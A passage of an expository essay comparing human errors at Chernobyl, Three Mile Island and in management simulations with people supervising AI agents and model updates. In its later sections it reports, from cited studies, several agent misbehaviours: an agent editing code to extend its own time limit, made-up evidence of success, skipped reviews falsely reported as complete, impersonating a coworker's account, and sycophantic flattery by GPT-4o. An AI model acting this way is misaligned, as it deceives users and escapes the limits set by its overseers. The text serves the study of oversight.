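Xenon built up again after the second reduction, because iodine from the hours at half power continued to turn into xenon while fewer neutrons destroyed it. On the same assumptions, however, the amount of xenon grew by only about a tenth between 23:10 and the start of the test, so xenon alone probably does not account for the fall in the margin from 26 to about 8. The loss of steam in the cooling channels also reduced the margin, because the cooling water in this type of reactor absorbs neutrons, and at low power there is less steam and more water. Soon after 01:00, operators started additional pumps,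 which reduced the steam further, and they had to withdraw more rods to hold the power at 200 megawatts.

The delay had moved the test from the afternoon to the night, and a new crew took over 50 minutes into the second power reduction. An hour later, the power reading was 200 megawatts. A reactor starting up after a long shutdown could show the same reading with hardly any xenon and many more control rods inserted. To tell the two states apart, the crew needed to know either the reactivity margin or what had happened the previous day.

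### The operators and the design

Dörner and Güss treat human error as the main cause of the accident. They cite the decision to go ahead at such low power, which they attribute partly to time pressure, and the fact that the technicians controlled the reduction by hand when they could have left it to the automatic system. In his earlier book *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner argued that the operator steered by the reactor's state at each moment and overlooked the process under way. The microworld teams made the same kind of error.

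INSAG-7 differs from this account on several points. Dörner and Güss write that a reactor should never run below 20 per cent of its capacity. The advisory group's first report on the accident, published in 1986 and based on Soviet information, had also said that the rules prohibited continuous operation below 700 megawatts. INSAG-7 corrected this, stating that no such rule existed, although there should have been one. It is also uncertain whether an operator caused the collapse to 30 megawatts, since the control system may have failed to respond properly. The two analyses that Dörner and Güss cite for their account date from 1986 and 1990, before this revision.

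The operators also had no instrument on the control desk that showed the margin continuously, so they had to get it from the plant's computer. Their instructions described the margin mainly as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. Nobody had explained to them that a low margin could make the emergency shutdown system itself dangerous.

That danger came from the design of the rods. Each rod had a section of graphite below its absorbing part, and graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the lowest part of the channel, so the reaction there could speed up before the absorbing part arrived. With almost all the rods withdrawn, this happened in many channels at once. As the power rose, more water turned to steam, which sped up the reaction further. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had observed the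 rods' effect in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it before the accident.

The operators had gone ahead with the test at less than a third of the lowest planned power and with a margin well below the limit, and in INSAG-7 the advisory group still considered human error a major element in the accident. But the group put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on an industry that had not passed on what it knew.

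The department store task is therefore stronger evidence than Chernobyl that people ignore a history they can see. The students had both flows on the page, whereas the operators had no reading for iodine or xenon and no continuous reading for the margin. From a closer look at the previous day's records, the operators could have inferred that the margin was likely to be low, but not that the shutdown button could make the power rise.

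## Failure to check one's own decisions, and what explains it

The MORO team that gave up on insecticide at least looked at the fly count a year later, although they misread it. Other teams never looked at the results of their decisions, or looked and carried on regardless. This failure lets the other errors continue, because people who don't compare results with expectations are unlikely to notice that they have forgotten a delay or a side effect.

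### Results that nobody used

One MORO team drew up a detailed campaign to change the Moros' diet and spent a lot of money on it, including on nutrition specialists. The following year they turned to other problems and never asked what the campaign had achieved. Dörner and Güss compare this kind of ballistic action to firing a cannonball, which nobody can steer once it is in the air.

The campaign had worked, but the team didn't check and so never found out. The Moros were eating less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle. Suppose the Moros ate 20 fewer animals a year. With a herd of 2,800 that grows by 150 a year, the team could have sold 20 more animals every year, or sold about 370 at once and kept a smaller herd.

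A CHOCO FINE team did check its decision to advertise its chocolate as modern. Market research showed that customers cared little about modernity, but the team left the advertising as it was. Dörner and Güss call this perceptual defence, which means disregarding information that conflicts with a decision. The team would have had no decision to defend if it had done the research first. Dörner and Güss suggest that the team was tired of discussing advertising, wanted to keep the peace or feared where a new discussion might lead.

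Teams also didn't examine their successes. One said, "Bitter chocolate works out well, but we know that already!" without asking why it sold or whether the reason could help them sell the other seven kinds. In another case, a team saw that bitter chocolate was selling well and raised the price. The low price had been one of the main reasons people bought it, and the team ended up earning less.

An unexamined success can also lead people to misjudge the next problem. One team correctly blamed weak sales on a lack of orders and took measures that worked. When a product later sold badly, they repeated those measures, but this time the cause was a shortage of sales representatives. They hadn't looked for another cause because they thought they already knew how sales worked.

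### Fixation in trained operators

In 1990, De Keyser and Woods described similar behaviour in professional operators of complex systems. Operators make a fixation error when they keep to an assessment or a course of action despite having had opportunities to revise it. Their first assessment is usually reasonable given what they know at the time, but they keep to it after the situation has changed. Holding on to one view of what is happening differs from cognitive lock-up, which, as the term is used here, means staying on one task.

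De Keyser and Woods found three patterns. In "everything but that", operators jump from one idea to another but never consider the right one. In "this and nothing else", they keep repeating the same action or checking the same instrument, although it doesn't help. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away the signs of trouble.

It is hard to say when an operator should have changed their mind, because many alarms are false and someone who reconsidered everything after each new reading would never form a coherent picture. Hindsight bias makes this judgment harder.

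### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to a reactor's steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure. It should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

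A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve was shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

The operators also misjudged how much water the reactor system held, because they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that helps control the pressure. This normally worked, but now steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. So when emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons a minute, they cut the flow to less than 100.

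About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. At full flow, the emergency pumps would have supplied water three times as fast. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The crew had several opportunities to notice the leak:

| Time | Sign of the leak | What the crew made of it |
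|---|---|---|
| First five minutes | The pressure fell while the level in the pressuriser rose | They thought the system held too much water |
| First two hours | The drain pipe from the valve was hotter than 93°C, which meant an open valve according to one emergency procedure | They were used to high readings from a small leak, and thought the pipe was still cooling down |
| 04:11 | An alarm signalled water in the bottom of the reactor building | They did not know where the water came from |
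| 04:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal because steam had displaced water in the core | They did not recognise the cause |
| About 05:00 | The main cooling pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water | They feared for the pumps and switched them off |

At 06:22, operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Shortly before, an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked by telephone whether this valve was shut. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also said that the crew had run out of other ideas, so it is unclear whether an outsider's fresh view ended the fixation. The operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and by then much of the core was no longer under water.

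The crew knew that something was wrong, so this is only partly a case of "everything is O.K." But for more than two hours they explained away or failed to understand each sign that the reactor was losing water.

### Limited capacity

One explanation for all these errors is that people can't process enough information. In his 1983 lecture, Dörner noted that people can store a great deal of linked knowledge but take in new information slowly and hold little of it in short-term memory. They also can't pursue many aims at once, so their aims compete for attention.

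Dörner described this competition with a formula for the "selection pressure" of an aim:

P(t) = min{ w / (1 + e^(−a(t−T))), w / (1 + e^(−b(T−t))) }

Here w is the importance of the aim, t is the present time and T reflects the deadline. The values a and b set how steeply the pressure rises before T and falls after it. At any moment, the person works on the aim with the highest pressure.

Suppose a and b are both 1. A mayor has a jobs programme with an importance of 10, due in month 10, and a swimming-pool repair with an importance of 4, due in month 8. In month 8, the pressure is 2.0 for the pool and 1.2 for the jobs programme, so the mayor works on the pool. A month later, the pressure is 1.1 for the pool and 2.7 for the jobs programme.

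Checking the results of last year's nutrition campaign has no deadline, so T in the formula is far in the future and the pressure stays close to zero, however important the check is. Ballistic action could therefore occur without any wish to avoid bad news.

As early as 1983, Dörner's explanation included people's confidence of succeeding as well as their capacity. In his model, a and b depend on this confidence, and changing it alone was enough to turn steady work into jumping between aims or getting stuck on details.

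Dörner expected people to have an "emergency reaction" when their confidence falls, in which they think less before acting, take the first option that seems usable and stop revising beliefs that experience contradicts. He assumed that the frequency of such reactions is 1 minus the person's own estimate of their chance of success. Someone who puts that chance at 0.8 would react this way about a fifth of the time.

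Dörner's least successful participants showed more aggression and avoidance than the rest, and reflected less on their own thinking. Some threatened factory workers with execution for sabotage. Others developed headaches, missed appointments or started debating the purpose of the experiment. However, all of this could be a result of doing badly as well as a cause. A computer program based on the theory seemed to behave like a human, but Dörner left open whether it could predict what real people would do.

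### Protecting a feeling of competence

By 2022, Dörner had come to see motivation as the main cause. He and Güss argue that people make these errors to protect their feeling of competence, and they reject limited mental capacity as the main explanation.

Dörner and Güss's theory includes three needs. Affiliation is the need for acceptance by other people, certainty is the need to know what will happen, and competence is the need to feel able to cope. They picture each need as a tank that can fill or drain. A smile fills the affiliation tank, a correct prediction fills the certainty tank, and any kind of success fills the competence tank. Even shouting at someone can count as a success if the other person falls silent. Rejection drains the affiliation tank, surprises drain the certainty tank, and both also drain the competence tank.

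An error begins when someone finds a task harder than expected and feels less competent. They become tense and concentrate on whatever might restore their sense of competence. Their thinking becomes quicker and rougher, so they overlook side effects and long-term effects. They then do something that brings relief, whether or not it helps with the problem.

Dörner and Güss list seven tendencies that can follow:

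| Tendency | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding | Keeps checking the situation for surprises | Some MORO groups spent 90 of their 180 minutes gathering information before their first decision |
| Flight | Turns to something more manageable | A CHOCO FINE team wrote a detailed plan that did not fit later events |
| Affirmative thinking | Notices only what fits existing beliefs | A team repeated its old remedy for weak sales |
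| Cognitive defence | Blocks or denies contrary information | A team kept its advertising despite the market research |
| Actionism | Acts in order to demonstrate competence | A MORO team drilled wells without discussing goals |
| Exploration | Admits ignorance and looks for information | Dörner and Güss consider this unlikely in people who feel incompetent |
| Affiliative action | Seeks help or acceptance from the group | A player dropped a good proposal after a teammate complained that he was starting again |

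They name the need for competence as a motive for 16 of the 24 errors, the need for certainty for seven and the need for affiliation for two. Three of these errors have two motives each. They attribute the remaining two errors to time pressure, which is not one of the three needs.

The theory explains the advertising case well. The team had a clear finding, so neither overload nor missing information convincingly explains why they ignored it.

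But the theory can also explain opposite behaviours after the fact. According to Dörner and Güss, teams that put off decisions protect their feeling of competence by avoiding the risk of failure. A team that wanted to stop making milk chocolate after a slight fall in sales protected that feeling by doing something bold. To test the theory, researchers would need to predict whether a team will put off a decision or do something bold.

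The classification is also inconsistent. Dörner and Güss list putting off decisions as safeguarding in one place and as exploration in another. They also list failing to analyse a problem's causes as exploration in one place and as cognitive defence in another. Other observers are unlikely to match behaviours to tendencies more consistently than the theory's developers.

### A working environment that hides the problem

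Safety researchers often look for the cause outside the operator. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that "operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs". An organisation therefore has to change the conditions in which operators work to reduce errors.

According to Dobbe, anyone controlling a process needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state and a model of how it behaves. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a goal and the means to achieve it, since they could have closed the backup valve or left the emergency pumps running. But the light misled them about the valve's position, and their training had given them a model in which a high level in the pressuriser meant plenty of water.

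The President's Commission found many other problems in the control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that cooling water would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

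Operators had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the level in the pressuriser was rising. The manufacturer and the regulator investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do in such a case.

When two crews make the same mistake, their situation is likely to be part of the cause. But the situation didn't fully determine what happened, because the Davis-Besse crew shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes. They also faced an easier emergency, since their plant was running at only 9 per cent power. The Commission still held that the operators at Three Mile Island had made some improper decisions.

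The environment also helps to explain the nutrition campaign. MORO participants had to ask the experimenter for most information, so the team could easily overlook the fall in beef consumption. The environment explains the advertising decision less well, because that team already had the research.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would reduce errors:

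| Main cause | Errors should become rarer when | Errors should continue when |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | People have more time or less to process | People feel competent but have too much to do |
| Protecting competence | A bad result does not reflect on the person checking it | People have time and clear information, but fear looking incompetent |
| Working environment | Instruments and training make the real state clear | People are calm and willing to check, but cannot see the result |

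The experiments on other errors don't clearly favor any one explanation. In Meij's shipboard fire task, making the first diagnosis harder had no effect on lock-up, which is evidence against capacity as the cause. In Fu and Gonzalez's beer game, a simpler screen lowered costs in the first game. This fits both the capacity and the environmental explanations, because the simpler screen gave people less to process and made the important information easier to find.

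Sterman's participants in the machinery game had all the information and no time limit, yet most of them did badly. About half of the students also failed the simplest department-store task, which only required them to add five people a minute. Some people don't understand how a stock accumulates, or don't apply what they know, and this explains that mistake better than overload, hidden information or injured pride.

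At Three Mile Island, the flood of alarms probably overloaded the operators at first, but their misunderstanding lasted long after the first few minutes. The plant's head of technical support, who arrived at about 4:45 a.m., thought the combination of high level and low pressure was very unusual, but he did not find the leak at first. He had made none of the earlier decisions, so he had no need to defend them. His difficulty suggests that confusing information and poor training were more important than pride, although pride may still have influenced the original crew.

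There is little direct evidence for the motivational explanation. Dörner and Güss cite research by van Doorn and colleagues in which people's reports of their everyday mistakes were related to how they rated their own worth and abilities. But people with a low opinion of themselves may report more mistakes. Dörner and Funke mention an experiment in which "motto goals", meant to help people with complex problems by arousing positive feelings, had no effect. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since people can feel good without feeling competent.

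An observer can't tell from people's errors what motivated them. The team behind the nutrition campaign would have looked the same whether it feared bad news, forgot to check, didn't think of asking or reasonably decided that other problems were more urgent. Dörner and Güss inferred the motives from the errors, so the same errors can't also serve as evidence for the motives. They usually worded these inferences cautiously, using terms such as "could be" or "probably".

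Participants' own words don't settle the question either. Dörner and Güss say the team that already knew about bitter chocolate may have been showing off its competence or trying to save time.

A proper test would have to change or measure the feeling of competence before the error occurs. For example, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they had done badly in a practice game, then count how often each group checked its results in the same simulation. They could also ask people to review identical results from their own decisions and from a stranger's. If people fail to check because they want to protect their feeling of competence, they should review the stranger's decisions more thoroughly than their own. Dörner and Güss suggest that future research test their theory with questionnaires and physiological measurements.

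### Intelligence, experience and success at work

If limited capacity were the main cause, people with high scores on intelligence tests should generally do better. Dörner reported that intelligence did not explain success, which seems to count against the capacity explanation. Previous education did not explain success either, and scientists did no better or worse than people from the humanities. Dörner and Funke say the successful mayors of Lohhausen were those who could stay calm and switch easily between analytic and more holistic thinking.

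A weak correlation can also result from poor measurement, however. If two tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, which indicate how consistently they measure something, the expected correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) · √(R₁ · R₂)

If the true correlation between intelligence and skill at governing a town is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.9 for the intelligence test and 0.4 for a single game, the expected measured correlation is only 0.30. With 48 people, as in Lohhausen, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction. The study could easily miss a real link, so its result is not strong evidence against the capacity explanation.

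Later researchers built smaller systems to get more reliable scores. Dörner and Funke report that tests of this type, called MicroDYN, predict school grades slightly better than reasoning tests alone. The international school study PISA used similar tasks in 2012, such as finding out how a ticket machine or an MP3 player works. But such systems are much simpler than a town, and Dörner and Funke quote a warning that "minimal complex systems run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems".

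It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to experts. Funke notes that microworld research concentrates on novices, while researchers in naturalistic decision making observe experts at their own work. The managers who played MORO and the pilots who ran the cold store were professionals, but these were not their usual tasks.

A 1993 flight-simulator study by Fischer, Orasanu and Montalvo came closer to participants' real work, giving crews several connected problems to handle. The less effective crews solved one problem to the detriment of another and did not prepare for what would come next, although there were written procedures for each problem. The operators at Three Mile Island were also professionals in their own control room, but they said they had never seen that combination of events in the plant or in training. These cases show that experts make errors like those in the microworlds,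 but they can't show how often.

Even if the same errors occur at work, a person's score in a microworld may not predict how well they do their job. School grades are only indirect evidence on this. Two vocational training institutes, one European and one German, have endorsed CHOCO FINE as a training system, but their endorsement doesn't show that people who do well in it become good managers.

Dörner and Funke also describe a training experiment in which participants became better at working out how a system behaved but not at controlling it. They conclude that no strategy works for every kind of complex problem. A good score in one microworld is therefore a poor basis for choosing power station supervisors, although the errors people make in the microworld can suggest what to watch for in the control room.

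## People supervising AI agents at work

Anyone who hands a task to an AI agent becomes its supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), calls this work real-time oversight. The supervisor monitors individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. Systemic oversight, by contrast, means following a system over many tasks and perhaps retraining it. Most of the evidence on real-time oversight comes from software developers. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studies them using the supervisory control framework that engineers developed for industrial plants and aircraft.

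### What the supervisor sees

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) explain that the user of an AI agent states a goal in ordinary language, a language model turns it into a plan, and connected software carries out the plan, for instance by editing files or using a browser. The agent's actions can drift from what the user wanted during planning or execution, which they call the goal-plan-execution gap.

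While the agent works, the supervisor can follow its trajectory, which contains the agent's written reasoning, its commands and the tools' output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes trajectories as long, dense and produced faster than a person can review them. Some agents also stop to ask for approval, for example before deleting a file. At the end, the supervisor gets the finished work, often with the agent's summary.

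In a survey of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields by Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent had agents that ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the work (cited in Wang, Wen and colleagues, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Less is known about individual users. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), earlier research asked developers how much autonomy they would accept, not how much they grant in practice.

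### A wrong folder at step 2

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a repository, a folder in which the program git records changes to files. At step 2 the agent looked for the repository and tried to move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. But it was still in a general folder called /app, where it built the whole site. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when git refused to record the files because there was no repository.

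No human supervised this run, but a supervisor could have made each of the errors described so far:

| Step | What happened | How a supervisor could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent tried to enter the repository but stayed in /app | Approving the command without reading it (automation complacency) |
| 6 | The agent ran git commands to prepare for its work, again with no output | Taking the absence of an error message as proof of success (judging from the current reading) |
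| 7 to 22 | The agent wrote every page of the site in /app | Commenting on the look of the pages (chasing the most visible problem), or not asking what the new files might affect in /app (overlooking side effects) |
| 23 | Git reported that there was no repository | Having the agent create one on the spot, which would remove the message but leave the intended repository without the site (ignoring how the present state came about) |
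| During repairs | The agent would try to correct the mistake | Sending new instructions before the agent has acted on the last ones (correcting again too soon), or working on this fault while another agent needs attention (cognitive lock-up) |
| At the end | The agent would report that it had finished | Accepting the report without opening the repository (ballistic action) |

The lack of output at step 2 showed only that the command had produced no error message, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the system had sent a signal. Asking for the name of the current folder would have exposed the mistake at once. But many commands print nothing when they succeed, so a supervisor who checked every time this happened would rarely find a fault.

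### Early errors and late symptoms

The website run was an extreme case of a common pattern. Zhao and colleagues analysed 1,184 failed and 610 successful agent runs on tasks done through text commands. In each failed run, they marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. An AI model drafted these labels, and two people checked every failed run.

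| | Median failed run | Website run |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | Step 7 | Step 2 |
| No recovery after this point | About step 12 | Step 6 |
| First visible sign | About step 16 | Step 23 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. A person who checked a run after ten steps would typically have done so after the decisive error but before any visible sign of it. The comparison with the systems in Pan's survey is rough, because those systems did other work and their steps may have been counted differently.

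Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the error occurred a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67 per cent of the run later.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

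A person reading these trajectories might have used the evidence that the agents ignored. Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs, but they didn't test this. An AI model assigned all the labels, and nobody has measured how closely human annotators would agree with it. The model placed the start of the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59 per cent of the 88 runs, though the human annotators had answered a slightly different question.

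Looking only at failures would also make early errors seem fatal more often than they are. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered, usually within about five steps. Failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps. A supervisor who stopped the agent at every wrong step would interrupt many runs in which the agent was about to recover, much as the impatient cold-store manager kept turning the dial.

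The two kinds of run are hard to tell apart in time. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI monitor only the beginning of each trajectory and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The monitor was right in 82 per cent of the cases it flagged, but even when it had the task's requirements, it found only 29 per cent of the runs that were past recovery. It flagged fewer than one in ten before that point. A human expert might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

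Wang and colleagues use a small model to show why noticing hidden errors matters so much in long runs. A run is either sound, flawed but still recoverable, or failed. If c is the probability that it is sound and x the probability that it is flawed, then from one step to the next:

c(t+1) = (1 − q)·c(t) + r·x(t)

x(t+1) = q·c(t) + (1 − r − b)·x(t)

Here q is the chance that a sound run acquires an error at a given step, r the chance that someone or something repairs a flawed run, and b the chance that a flawed run fails permanently. Suppose q is 0.03 and b is 0.05. If nobody repairs errors, the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps is 11 per cent. It rises to 31 per cent if r is 0.05, and to 64 per cent if r is 0.25. These values are illustrative, and some real errors are harder to notice than others. For an error like the one at step 2, r is close to zero until the symptom appears.

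The models in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks. The study is therefore better evidence of how failures develop than of how often they happen now.

### Approvals, plans and passing tests

People who must approve many actions in a row may stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue and connect it with automation complacency and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how often users approve actions without reading them. A high approval rate would not show that users had stopped reading, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything a reliable agent proposed.

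For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. They preferred to prepare the task carefully and review the result.

Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between." Some had worked out the plan in detail with the agent, so they understandably trusted it. But checking a plan shows only whether the intended approach was sensible. The plan to build the website in the repository was sound, but the agent carried it out in the wrong place.

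An agent can also depart from a user's instructions when it meets an obstacle. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. When some experiments took too long in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the plan and the final result could have missed this.

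Developers also relied heavily on tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Several told Dhanorkar and colleagues that reading test results was far quicker than reading the code, but that relying on the results worked only if the tests were good. A test that covers one function can't detect that a change has broken something elsewhere. Some developers did take such side effects seriously, and felt they had to review all the code again after an agent fixed one fault, because the agent might have changed other parts.

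Not every developer worked this way. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, and several gave agents much more freedom with prototypes than with software already in use. Others divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately, which partly explains why they saw little need to watch the agent. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same large technology company, as did the researchers, so the interviews show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

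### Looking too little and looking at the wrong things

A supervisor who approves the command at step 2 without reading it is complacent. One who reads every page of the website carefully but never asks where the files are makes a different error, as does one who checks the result at step 10, sees no sign of trouble and never looks again. Simply trying harder would help the first supervisor much more than the other two.

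An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate complacency from checking the wrong things. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the required check fail, and in two it had a hidden fault that the check did not detect. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

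One task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds, but running the supplied example again didn't reveal the fault. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result, participants corrected 28 and left 43. They failed to correct them for different reasons:

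| What happened | Faults left in the code |
|---|---|
| Participants relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the fault but did not correct it successfully | 4 |

Participants failed to look any further for only six of the 43 uncorrected faults. For 28 others, they checked further but did not find the fault. For 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

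The second-round results support this reading. After seeing how they had done on their first three tasks, participants corrected 51 per cent of the hidden faults, up from 28 per cent in the first round. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of these checks produced evidence of the fault, and participants recognised it more reliably. Practice may have helped, or participants may have suspected that the tasks contained traps.

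But complacency and misdirected checking are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Rerunning an example takes little effort, and some people may do it mainly to feel that they have checked. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of this difference must be the time needed to correct the fault, so the difference alone doesn't show that longer checking led to success.

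Complacency also appears to return quickly after an obvious fault. Participants corrected a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, however, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The experiment may overstate how badly people supervise agents on work that matters to them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. Success also depended on the fault, ranging from 8 per cent for one task to 75 per cent for another.

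### Bainbridge's irony

People usually hand work to an agent because it is good at the work, but its ability can make them worse at supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's argument that the more an automatic system in an industrial plant can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared when they are needed most. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. For example, if only one result in 200 has a fault, 199 of the reviewer's checks will find nothing.

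Programming skill seems to matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language corrected 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are imprecise. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others, which suggests that using agents does not in itself teach people to check them.

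It is less certain that using agents weakens these skills. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said her coding skills were "getting rusty". A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues took a long time to change something as small as a font size because he had not written the code. He was unfamiliar with that particular program, which can happen without any loss of general skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but neither study involved supervising an agent.

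Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that users have to authorise as a plan unfolds. That makes the task more demanding, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn it. The beer-game players in Fu and Gonzalez's experiment did learn, but each of their games ended with a clear cost figure. A developer who accepts an agent's work may never discover a hidden fault, or may discover it too late to connect it with the check that missed it.

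### Pausing, replaying and questioning

None of these studies of supervisors varied how long an agent's error stayed hidden or included agent actions with unnoticed effects elsewhere. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did include hidden faults, but they were already in the code when participants checked it. The claim that people supervising agents will neglect delays and side effects is therefore an inference from the cold store, the beer game and the other simulations. Agents differ from those systems in several ways that weaken this inference.

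When a supervisor stops an agent, the code stays as it is while they think, whereas a fire or a herd of cattle keeps changing. A person can also fix some errors after the point at which the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study never recovered. Even at step 23, someone could have moved the finished website into the right folder. But as Passi and Singh point out, a pause button only helps if the user can tell when to press it.

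Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A supervisor would probably have noticed the waiting before the changed name. Ending the run would have stopped the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

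The trajectory gives supervisors a better record than the crew at Three Mile Island had, and they can sometimes return an agent to an earlier state and let it try again. This works only if the error arose after that state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the cause was something like the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

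Retrying can even recreate the problem of the slow shower tap. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test of agents' ability to recover, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of trials. A supervisor who restarts an agent without checking what it has already sent runs the same risk.

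Supervisors can also question an agent, which they can't do with a reactor. The answers are useful but need checking. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its reasons around 10 per cent of the time, and still sounded confident when it was. Zhao and colleagues found made-up evidence of success in 26 per cent of failed runs, usually starting when the run could no longer recover. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68 per cent of runs. In four out of five of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

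Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent during a run was also unreliable, and one preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. Starting again on a short programming task wastes little time or work.

The older experiments apply most strongly to supervising an agent when it acts in a system that keeps changing and cannot simply be restarted. In a simulated vending business that Wang and colleagues mention, every AI model tested had runs that went wrong, for reasons such as misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders. A person supervising such a business would face the same kind of delays as a player of the beer game, but the agent would have placed the orders in the supply line.

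## Developers supervising changes to AI models

A company that changes an AI model affects a very large number of conversations and tasks at once and sees few of them directly, whereas the supervisor of an AI agent watches one task at a time. The company's developers work in a slow control loop in which they change the model, read the results of some tests, release the new version, and learn about other effects from users over the following days or months.

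In Brehmer and Elg's terms, this is mostly an information delay. The new version behaves differently from the moment of release, but developers take time to find out. Some effects also build up slowly, for instance as people come to rely on a chatbot for personal advice. Developers have one advantage over reactor operators in that they can keep the previous version of a model and switch back to it.

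### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, the US company OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

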